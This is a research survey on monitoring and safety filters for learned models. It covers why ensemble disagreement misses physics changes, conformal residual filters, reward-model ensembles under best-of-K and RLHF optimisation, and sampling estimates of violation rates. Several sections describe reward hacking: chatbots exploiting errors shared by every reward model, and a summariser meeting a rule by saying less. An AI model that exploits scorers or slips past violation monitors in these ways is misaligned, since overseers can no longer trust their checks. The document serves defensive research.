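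The experiment used 200 pairs of simulations for each change. Both runs in a pair started from the same state and used the same actions, but the world changed partway through one of them. The predictors received real frames throughout and predicted one step ahead. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run.

| Change | Physical error | Observed residual | Disagreement |
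|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove, at that step | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| New lighting, same physics | no true change | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. The harmless lighting change raised disagreement more than any physical change did. A disagreement threshold that flags 5% of unchanged runs flagged only 2% of the runs on the slippery floor.

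When the shove happens, the predictors have not yet received a frame that shows it, so it has not changed their inputs and cannot affect their disagreement. Two steps later the displaced block is in view, but disagreement is 0.74 times its normal level and flags 3% of runs.

When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar block movement, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in all five movement groups. Differences in movement therefore do not explain the lower disagreement. Disagreement and movement are correlated at 0.57 in these data, and the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so the extra movement should have raised disagreement.

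### Why the predictors missed the change

The encoder had not discarded all the evidence of slipperiness before it reached the predictors. Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier to tell latent states on the slippery floor from those on the normal one, and it ranked a slippery example above a normal one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

They then altered the two older frames in the predictors' input and left the current frame and action unchanged. In one version they replaced the older frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion. In another they replaced them with frames from a different run.

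Removing the motion had little effect, even on the slippery floor, where predicting where the block will go requires knowing its speed. The error in latent states rose by 2% to 3% for the three predictors and fell by 2.5% for the original published model. Disagreement rose by about 5%. Substituting another scene raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors use what past frames show but make almost no use of how the block moved between them.

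The training data explain this. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action nearly determine the next frame. Friction was also the same in every training episode. The predictors could do well without learning to infer speed or friction from past frames.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not help. Disagreement is computed from the members' predictions, so if no prediction depends on the block's motion, no measure of disagreement can either. Training on several levels of friction might fix this case, but the next deployment could differ in something else that was constant in training, such as the block's weight.

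The argument is convincing for members that differ only in their starting weights or data subsets, but for other ensembles it is a prediction. Training gave the predictors no reason to use the block's motion, but it didn't force them all to ignore it in the same way. Members with larger random differences might therefore disagree about unusual motion, as ensembles with random heads may do on unfamiliar features. Khan and Šiljak suggest testing different encoders and adding a fixed random function to each member, but have not done so. The experiment also gives a better explanation of why disagreement doesn't rise than of why it falls.

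The ensemble had only three members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model, and their error on held-out data was more than twice as large. Better training could change how often the alarm goes off, but it is less likely to change the explanation, since the published model did not account for the block's motion either. The position readings were also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels when the typical prediction error was 7.9. Correcting for this made the slippery-floor result slightly stronger, at 3.04 times the normal error. The study covers one task in one simulator and has no violation labels, so it cannot show whether a block ending up in an unexpected place counts as a violation.

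### Familiar conditions and long predictions

When conditions had not changed, disagreement was useful for predictions one step ahead, where its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56. But a planner usually predicts many steps ahead by feeding the model its own predictions, and by step 15 of such a rollout the correlation had fallen to 0.22. Combining all the steps makes disagreement look better, because both disagreement and error grow with time. In the combined data, the step number ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

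In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied long rollouts in the recurrent world models behind Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images, on four simulated control tasks. They measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five additional networks that predicted the next latent state. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, even as the gap between the imagined and true positions of the robot's body kept growing.

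Berger and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards states that were common in training. A rollout that starts in an unfamiliar state drifts towards familiar ones, even if the real robot would not go there, and the networks' predictions agree in familiar states. The models also overestimated the reward along these rollouts. A violation model applied to the imagined states could underestimate costs for the same reason if the familiar states are mostly safe, but Berger and colleagues measured only rewards.

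Part of the fall in disagreement may be regression to the mean, because the starting states were chosen for having the highest disagreement. This cannot explain the rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low while the error grew. The evidence for the pull is weaker, because it consists mainly of plots of a few rollouts.

Khan and Šiljak did not find such a pull. In familiar conditions, their ensemble's disagreement rose steadily over 50 steps. The two studies used different kinds of model, and one took its actions from a trained policy while the other used a script that sought contact with the block. Either difference could have affected the results. But both results undermine the use of disagreement to judge long plans. In the recurrent models, disagreement can fall as the error grows, and in the block-pushing models it rises but barely distinguishes large errors from small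 ones at the same step.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports a much stronger correlation between disagreement and error, but for errors in the latent features instead of physical errors. Vakalis tested five predictors that share a frozen encoder, as in the block-pushing study, on a simulated running robot. The rank correlation was 0.678 when the robot's actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, no better than chance, when its actions were random.

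Disagreement among the five predictors can rank errors in the features well even when all five miss most of an effect that a planner needs. Vakalis also checked whether they could predict how small changes in the actions would affect the robot's speed. Their predictions explained at most about 6% of the variation in these effects, while features computed from the real outcomes explained about 39%.

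The correlation between disagreement and error also depends on the kind of model. It was 0.776 for a second family of world models and 0.417 for a third. Vakalis added a measure of each input's distance from the training data, using a formula fixed in advance on the first family. This made the ranking slightly worse for both the second and third families.

Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic about using a model's internal signals to detect its errors. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, they argue that errors in world models concentrate where training data are thin. They trained one large model on 200 tasks and tested three internal signals, including how much its predictions vary with the initial random noise. All three tracked the prediction error on about 9,000 held-out sequences from those tasks. Fast-moving scenes inflated the signals, so they divided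 each one by the amount of motion.

These findings are compatible with the slippery-floor result. The held-out sequences followed the same physics as the training data, so unfamiliar situations were a likely source of error. On the slippery floor, the block's position and the push could both be familiar while the outcome was new. Khan and Šiljak make the same distinction, classifying the lighting change as covariate shift and the changes in physics as concept shift, and argue that disagreement responds mainly to covariate shift. Even that response can be weak. With unfamiliar action sequences, the physical error had risen to 2.6 times its normal level by the tenth imagined step, while disagreement had risen to only 1.2 times.

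### Comparing predictions with what happened

The observed residual did rise when the physics changed, because it depends on the outcome as well as the prediction. With both thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the residual flagged 85% of runs at the step of the 80-pixel shove, while disagreement flagged 6%. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this residual to control a robot's safety filter.

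At each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the new camera image. It then draws a ball around its next prediction, with a radius based on recent distances, and searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety score. If even that state is safe enough, the robot carries out its planned action. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over. When predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely interferes.

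The radius comes from a version of conformal prediction that adjusts itself during use. Suppose the operator wants at most a share *a* of the distances to exceed the radius. The filter uses the value that a share $1 - a_t$ of past distances stay below, and updates $a_t$ after each step:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(a - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest distance exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Cao and Bansal use *a* = 0.2 and η = 0.05. Each miss then lowers $a_t$ by 0.04, which enlarges the next ball, and each hit raises it by 0.01. One miss balances four hits, so the long-run share of misses settles at 20%.

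This update does not require new conditions to resemble old ones. After *T* steps, the share of misses is within 17/*T* of the target, which is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100. However, the filter caps the radius at a value set on familiar trajectories, to exclude absurd states. With the cap, the guarantee holds only if new trajectories resemble the familiar ones. This guarantee also limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails.

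Cao and Bansal tested the new filter on a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble filter of Seo and colleagues treats high disagreement as unsafe, but disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Across the whole map, disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside. The residual rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

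A residual has to include evidence from outside the model. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a filter's threshold based on errors in the filter's own safety predictions. In its original tests, the method led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold. In the slippery zone, however, its error score stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed. The score compares one learned safety estimate with another made a step later. Both estimates came from training inside the same faulty world model, so they could agree and still be wrong.

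Cao and Bansal replayed recorded action sequences under three conditions on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin. In one, they added a sudden jerk to the throw, and the ensemble filter and the new filter both prevented many of the failures. The jerk is an unfamiliar action, and actions are part of the ensemble's input. In another, they delayed the camera images. Each image still looked normal, and the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. In a simulated task with changed timing or delayed images, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the robot before the task was finished.

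The main drawback of the residual is that it exists only after the robot has acted and the next image has come in, so it cannot prevent the first surprising step. It is no help if a car leaves the road on that step. It helps when a change persists and the robot still has time to recover, as in the slippery zone. A planner also cannot use the residual to compare imagined actions, because the robot has not taken them yet. The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for the ensemble filter, but this was fast enough for the robot arm.

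For violation models, the more serious difficulty is getting the true label. A dynamics model can be checked against the next camera image, but a violation model's residual is the gap between its prediction and a label of whether a violation occurred. A sensor can sometimes supply that label, for example when a robot bumps into a wall, but someone usually has to judge a chatbot's reply. A dynamics model's residual can't replace the label. If a warehouse closes a corridor to its robots, the dynamics model still predicts their movements accurately, so its residual stays small even though every trip through the corridor is now a violation.

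## Optimisation against an ensemble of reward models

An agent can also cause distribution shift. When developers train a chatbot to get high scores, or show users only its highest-scoring replies, its output moves towards replies that the scorer overrates. Most evidence on how ensembles perform under this policy-induced shift comes from reward models.

### How optimisation finds a scorer's errors

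The simplest form of optimisation is *best-of-K selection*. A chatbot writes *K* replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one reply in 1,000. A set of 1,024 replies then has a 64% chance of containing at least one overrated reply, and if it does, one of them will usually be selected.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems. As they raised the number of candidate answers, the accuracy of the selected answers rose to 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which such a decline is inevitable.

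Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot instead of selecting among its replies. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's output has moved from that of the original model. If β is the weight of this penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original chatbot, *r* the learned reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose one kind of reply makes up 0.1% of the original output, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above everything else. At β = 0.5 its share rises to 0.7%, and at β = 0.1 it rises to 96%. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the damage from a wrong reward depends on the same exponential of the error divided by β.

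An error that affects 0.1% of ordinary replies would hardly show up in a test on them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy on the training distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the optimised policy's replies.

### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble of *J* reward models gives each reply *J* scores, and there are three common ways to turn them into one:

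$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_j r_j, \qquad \text{variance-penalised: } \bar r - w D,$$

where *D* is the variance of the scores and *w* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five models score reply X at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all score reply Y at 1.5. The mean favours X, by 2 to 1.5. The worst case favours Y, because the lowest score of X is −2. With *w* = 0.5, the penalised score of X is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, so Y wins again. If all five models wrongly scored a third reply at 3, it would win under every rule.

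Comparing mean and penalised scoring is a cleaner test of disagreement than most experiments in safe reinforcement learning. In those experiments, a disagreement penalty might help only because it adds a safety margin. In best-of-K selection, subtracting the same margin from every score does not change which reply is selected, so if the penalty improves the selected replies, disagreement must be higher on the overrated ones.

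### A test with a synthetic standard

To have a true reward that was easy to measure, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts. In a second version of the data, they reversed 25% of the choices to approximate how often human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, but with different randomly initialised heads and data orders.

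In the main best-of-K test, the reward models had 44 million parameters and *K* went up to 12,500. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as *K* grew under mean scoring, but not under worst-case or variance-penalised scoring. Disagreement between the models therefore helped to identify overrated replies in this setting.

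In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which held back the chatbot's improvement.

Coste and colleagues also recorded the ensemble's variance during reinforcement learning. With mean scoring, it almost tripled with clean labels and grew to about 2.5 times its starting value with noisy ones. With the variance penalty, it rose only slightly with clean labels and by about 20% with noisy ones.

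They take this as a sign that the penalty stops the chatbot from exploiting individual models. The better gold scores support that interpretation, but the low variance alone would not. The penalty trains the chatbot to keep disagreement low, which it can do by avoiding errors or by moving to errors that all members share. An operator who penalises disagreement during training therefore cannot treat low disagreement in the same ensemble as independent evidence of safety.

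### A test with human preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences and varied what the ensemble members shared. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On in-distribution data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

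The reward models' scores diverged once selection began. Among the largest models, with about 3 billion parameters, a model that chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post scored its choice 0.15 points higher than separately pretrained models did. When it chose the best of 64, the gap was 0.53 points. With models that shared its pretraining, the gaps were only 0.06 and 0.25 points. Those models shared more of its errors, so comparing scores with them revealed less than half as much of its overrating. Even the larger gaps don't include errors that all the models made.

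Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The reward models' rankings of the chatbot's summaries diverged as training went on, especially when the models were pretrained separately or the KL penalty was weak.

The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the original model, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

| Scoring | Separate pretraining | Shared pretraining |
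|---|---|---|
| Mean of five | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Worst of five | 88.3% | 86.8% |

The average single model won 85.3% of the time. Separate pretraining more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble, but subtracting the members' disagreement from their average score was no better than using the average alone. With the smallest reward models, of 220 million parameters, though, this penalty slightly raised the win rate of separately pretrained ensembles, from 72.1% to 73.1%.

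Ensembles did not stop the decline under strong optimisation. With the smallest models and mean scoring, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average summary score from −0.40 to −1.78 for single models, from −0.39 to −1.31 for ensembles with shared pretraining, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for ensembles with separate pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that the chatbots had learned in training. In one test, the chatbot answered with a list about half the time, whether it was trained against the ensemble or against three of its five members. Only about 8% of replies in the human preference data were lists, and preferred replies were lists no more often than rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so neither averaging nor a disagreement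 penalty could remove them.

Their explanation is that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can push replies into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Why both results can be right

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a result that reconciles most of the two studies' findings. As an ensemble of $J$ reward models grows, a chatbot optimised against its mean score approaches one optimised against the average score over infinitely many training runs with different random seeds. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$. If that infinite average equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble solves the problem. But if reward models tend to overrate lists whatever the seed, enlarging the ensemble still leads to a chatbot that overuses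 them.

Evaluating against the synthetic standard also misses some shared errors. If the gold scorer scores lists higher than people would, a small model that learns this preference from the scorer's choices counts as correct. Using human preference data does not remove the problem, because the usual judge is itself a learned model. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced their judge with a language model that had not learned from the same preferences, they found more cases in which further training made the replies worse.

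The theorem covers only averaging, so it does not explain why a disagreement penalty helped in one study and not in the other. Two differences in design may explain it. The penalty helped most when the labels were noisy and the models small, which probably made individual errors larger. The study where it helped also searched up to 12,500 candidates, compared with 64 in the other. The penalty matters more when there are enough candidates to include a reply that one member greatly overrates. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

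### How the error grows with search

Afrin and Shihab, whose work separates shared from individual error, also derive how far an ensemble can overrate the reply it selects. Let *b* be the average offset of the ensemble's mean score, and $z_k$ the rest of its error on candidate *k*. The selected reply's error is at most *b* plus the largest $z_k$. Assume that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *v*. For any positive number *t*,

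$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{1}{t}\log\sum_{k=1}^K \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le b + \sqrt{2 v \log K}.$$

*v* is called a variance proxy. It equals the variance for normal errors and can be larger for others. The table applies the bound, with normal errors and no offset, to the earlier ensembles A, whose members share most of their error, and B, whose members share none.

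| Ensemble | v | Limit at K = 16 | Limit at K = 1,024 | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.042 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.040 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, because it depends on the square root of that number's logarithm. Even with infinitely many members of the same kind, A would have a *v* of 0.04 and a limit of 0.74 at 1,024 candidates.

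If the errors are normal and independent, as in the two examples, and the reply with the highest mean score is selected, the members' expected disagreement does not rise with this overstatement. For normal variables, the spread around an average is statistically independent of the average, so selecting for a high mean does not change how much the members are expected to disagree. For ensemble A, the expected disagreement on the selected reply is 0.008 whether there are two candidates or a million, while the expected overstatement grows with the number of candidates.

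This is compatible with the rising disagreement in the two founding studies. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot, and the ensemble members' individual errors can grow on its unfamiliar replies. In the best-of-64 test, a single reward model selected the replies, so its own error set its scores apart from the others'. Neither cause is present when the ensemble's mean score is used to select from a fixed chatbot's replies.

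Afrin and Shihab tested how the error grows with real reward models. With two models from one family, the largest average error among the candidates rose from 0.17 to 1.02 standardised points as *K* went from 2 to 32. They then used replies from two small chatbots to compare a single model with a panel of four models from three families. At 32 candidates, the panel reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one chatbot and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The bound held but was loose, at three to four times these values.

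The panel improved the choice of reply less than it improved the score. *Regret*, the gap in quality between the best candidate and the selected one, fell only from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These figures are less reliable because the "true" quality came from another learned model and the panels differed in composition as well as size.

A second test avoided both problems. It used mathematics problems with known answers and compared every panel that five reward models could form. The full panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and its overstatement was lower by 0.107. With 32 candidates, worst-case and disagreement-penalised scoring each picked a correct answer on 10.8% of problems, while the plain mean did so on 10.0%. There were only 120 test problems, so this difference could be due to chance. The chatbot was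 also weak, with only 3% of its answers correct.

To use the bound, an operator has to know *v*. Because *v* includes the shared error, estimating it requires outside measurements of quality. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on *v* from labelled pairs of replies. With 80 pairs, the typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The bound also assumes that the average and spread of the errors stay the same during the search, but further training of the chatbot can change both.

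### Using disagreement to find and repair errors

Developers can also search deliberately for replies on which reward models disagree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Adv-RM*, a method that trains a language model to write replies that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. The second model's low score suggests that the first one is wrong. Developers then pair about 1,000 of these replies, marked as rejected, with ordinary good replies, marked as preferred, and retrain the reward model with these pairs added to its training data, which requires no new human labels.

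The attack worked on large, highly ranked reward models. Human judges confirmed that a model with 27 billion parameters had scored the worse reply higher in 100% of cases, one with 70 billion in 83% and one with 340 billion in 79%. The first gave high scores to replies that merely repeated the prompt, the second to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

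Bukharin and colleagues also used a gold scorer to measure when disagreement indicates low quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary replies, where disagreement was therefore almost useless, and −0.70 on the adversarial replies. However, the attack favours replies that the second model scores low, so much of the stronger correlation may only mean that the second model can detect very bad text. The contrast still suggests why a disagreement penalty can add noise early in training, when most replies are ordinary, and become useful later.

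After two rounds of repair, the attack stopped working. Chatbots trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. The process took about three times as much computing as standard training. But a failed attack means only that the search no longer finds replies on which the two models disagree. If both models overrate lists, the attack is not rewarded for producing them, and the repair does not correct that error.

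Choosing training prompts by disagreement, without an attack, has less support. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained chatbots on prompts where reward models disagreed and compared them with chatbots trained on random prompts. The first group scored higher in all three pairs of runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but three pairs are too few to rule out chance.

Another approach measures novelty directly instead of relying on disagreement between reward models. In the mathematics test described above, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the chatbot's typical answers. The network's error is large on unusual answers, and they subtract it from the reward. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 candidates. The penalty can catch an unusual answer even if every reward model overrates it. But a violation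 can look typical, and the penalty would then favour it.

### From preference scores to a cost limit

A preference score only has to rank the replies to a prompt correctly, but a cost limit also depends on the score's absolute level, which training on comparisons does not determine. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the best-of-K choice unchanged, but it can move every reply across a cost limit.

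Centring the scores near zero, as Eisenstein and colleagues also do, does not solve this problem, because a score of zero then means "about average for this pair" rather than "safe". Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a reply that opens with a refusal and then provides the dangerous instructions anyway. That reply may win a comparison with one that gives the instructions directly, but both are violations.

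Labels on single replies, such as "violation" or "no violation", do fix the level. One task in *Helping or Herding?* comes close to this case. Its reward models learned from such labels to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source, so they are violation models in the sense used here. Ensembles helped only a little on this task, and separate pretraining made little difference. Under every ensemble member, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A vague summary may contain no false statements, so the violation models were not clearly wrong. The summariser may have met the rule by saying less, much as the agent in Car-Racing avoided skids by standing still.

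The search bound also applies to costs, with its sign reversed. If a system picks the reply with the lowest predicted cost, the true cost is on average at most $b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$ above the prediction, where *b* is now the average amount by which the ensemble underestimates cost. With ensemble A, no offset and an average predicted cost of 0.1 for the selected replies, the true average could be as high as 0.58 with 16 candidates and 0.86 with 1,024. An offset does not affect which reply is chosen, because it cancels when the system compares replies to the same prompt, but it does affect whether a predicted cost falls below a fixed limit. If the ensemble underestimates every cost by 0.3, the bound for 16 candidates rises to 0.88, while the disagreement within the ensemble stays the same.

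Most systems use a violation model as a filter and select for something else, such as helpfulness, so the search optimises against the violation model indirectly. Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's replies are violations that every member of the ensemble passes, and that these replies also look the most helpful. If the system returns the most helpful-looking reply that every member passes, these violations make up 0.1% of returned replies with one candidate, 1.6% with 16 and 64% with 1,024, even though the violation models have not changed.

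## Estimating the violation rate from a labelled sample

If every ensemble member classifies a violation as acceptable, their scores can't reveal it, so finding it requires a label from outside the ensemble. A few hundred labels can be enough for a useful estimate of the violation rate if people label randomly selected cases.

### What a clean sample supports

Suppose a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen actions and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

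$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred clean cases therefore support the claim that the violation rate is below 1%. The exact minimum is 299, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates. The 3/n shortcut is slightly too cautious for small samples. For 20 clean cases it gives an upper bound of 15%, while the exact bound in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is 13.9%.

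The cases must be independent, so it matters what counts as a case. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the bound to whole episodes of a simulated robot and finds that about 45 episodes without a violation support a violation rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Three hundred actions from three episodes would be much weaker evidence than 300 actions from different episodes, because actions within an episode resemble one another.

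The bound is also only an upper limit on the violation rate, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never occurred in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such effects look more common than they are. A system with a true violation rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 300 clean cases. A reviewer who expects to find one violation needs 473 cases to support "below 1%", and has to fix that number in advance because adding cases until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

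Sampling cannot practically establish a very low upper limit on the violation rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure.

### Letting disagreement choose the cases

When violations are rare, a purely random sample consists almost entirely of harmless cases. An operator can label more of the cases on which the ensemble disagrees, as long as every case keeps a known chance $\pi_i$ above zero of being in the sample. Each violation found then counts as one divided by its chance:

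$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where *N* is the number of all cases and $Y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation with a 20% chance of selection counts as five when the sample includes it and as zero when it doesn't, so it counts as one on average. This holds however the operator chose the chances, so disagreement does not have to be calibrated.

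Here is an example with 10,000 cases:

| Disagreement | Cases | Chance of selection | Labels | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Low | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The estimated violation rate is (150 + 100)/10,000 = 2.5%. Counting only the high-disagreement cases would give 1.5%, and dividing the 32 violations by the 380 labels would give 8.4%.

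The two heavily weighted low-disagreement violations cause most of the uncertainty. If the operator selects each case independently, every violation found adds $(1-\pi)/\pi^2$ to the estimated variance of the total. That is 20 for each of the 30 high-disagreement violations and 2,450 for each of the two low-disagreement ones, or 600 + 4,900 = 5,500. The standard error is 74 violations, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 4.0% for the violation rate. Finding one more low-disagreement violation would have raised the estimate to 3.0%, and finding one fewer would have lowered it to 2.0%.

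Finding no violations in the low-disagreement group would have been more misleading. The estimate would have been 1.5%, with an apparent interval of 1.0% to 2.0%. But 180 clean labels only support the conclusion that the group's rate is below about 1.7%, so there could be another 150 violations, and the total rate could be 3%.

The next table shows how the standard error depends on the quality of the disagreement signal and on how the operator uses it. Each row assumes 250 violations in total and about 380 labels.

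| Violations with high / low disagreement | Chance of selection, high / low | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 150 / 100 | 20% / 2% | 0.74 points |
| 150 / 100 | 3.8% / 3.8% | 0.80 points |
| 150 / 100 | 11% / 3% | 0.67 points |
| 25 / 225 | 20% / 2% | 1.05 points |

In the last row, violations are equally common in both groups, so disagreement does not help predict them. The estimate is still right on average, but less precise than one from uniform sampling. The third row shows that the original design used too many labels on high-disagreement cases, even though disagreement did help predict violations there.

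If cases on which all members agreed had zero chance of being labelled, the operator could not find the violations among them, however many other cases they labelled.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses similar weights to estimate how often a fine-tuned language model fails when failures are rare. It samples from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then weights each failure by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This estimate also becomes imprecise when a few failures carry most of the weight, and it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

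### Combining labels with predictions

The weighted estimate ignores the violation model's own verdicts. *Prediction-powered inference* uses them and corrects their average error with a labelled sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a rate as

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big),$$

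where *f* is the model's prediction, the first average covers *N* unlabelled cases and the second covers *n* labelled ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of flagged cases, minus false alarms, plus misses.

Suppose a violation model flags 2% of 10,000 unlabelled actions. Auditors label another 500 random actions, and find that the model flagged ten of them, one wrongly, and missed four violations. The estimate is 2% + (4 − 1)/500 = 2.6%. The 95% interval is

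$$\hat v \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where the two variances are those of the model's errors and of its predictions. Here it is 2.6% ± 0.9 points. The 500 labels alone contain 13 violations, which gives the same estimate but an interval of ± 1.4 points. Without the predictions, an interval of ± 0.9 would take about 1,150 labels.

The method does not assume that the model is accurate or calibrated, because the correction accounts for the model's errors, even errors that all ensemble members share, including constant ones. But the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same conditions, and the model must not have been trained on either. The interval also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when errors are rare. If the 500 labels had revealed no errors, the formula would make no allowance for model error, although up to 0.6% of actions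 could still be misses.

A poor model can make this estimate less precise than one from the labels alone. The usual remedy is to multiply every prediction by a constant λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the labels-only estimate, so in large samples the estimate with the best λ is at least as precise.

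*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested the approach on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts had marked 52.5% of the conversations as risky, while a language-model judge flagged about 65.5%. Despite this overestimate, combining the judge's verdicts with 100 expert labels gave intervals as narrow as 143 to 157 expert labels would have given alone. However, about half of the conversations were risky, so the test does not show how much the method reduces the number of expert labels needed when violations are rare.

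*Active statistical inference* combines the predictions with unequal chances of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the estimate

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(X_i) + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if case *i* has a label and 0 if not. The weights now apply to the model's errors instead of to the violations. In the example with 10,000 cases, the two low-disagreement violations would no longer need a large weight if the model had flagged them. If it had passed them, they would widen the interval as before.

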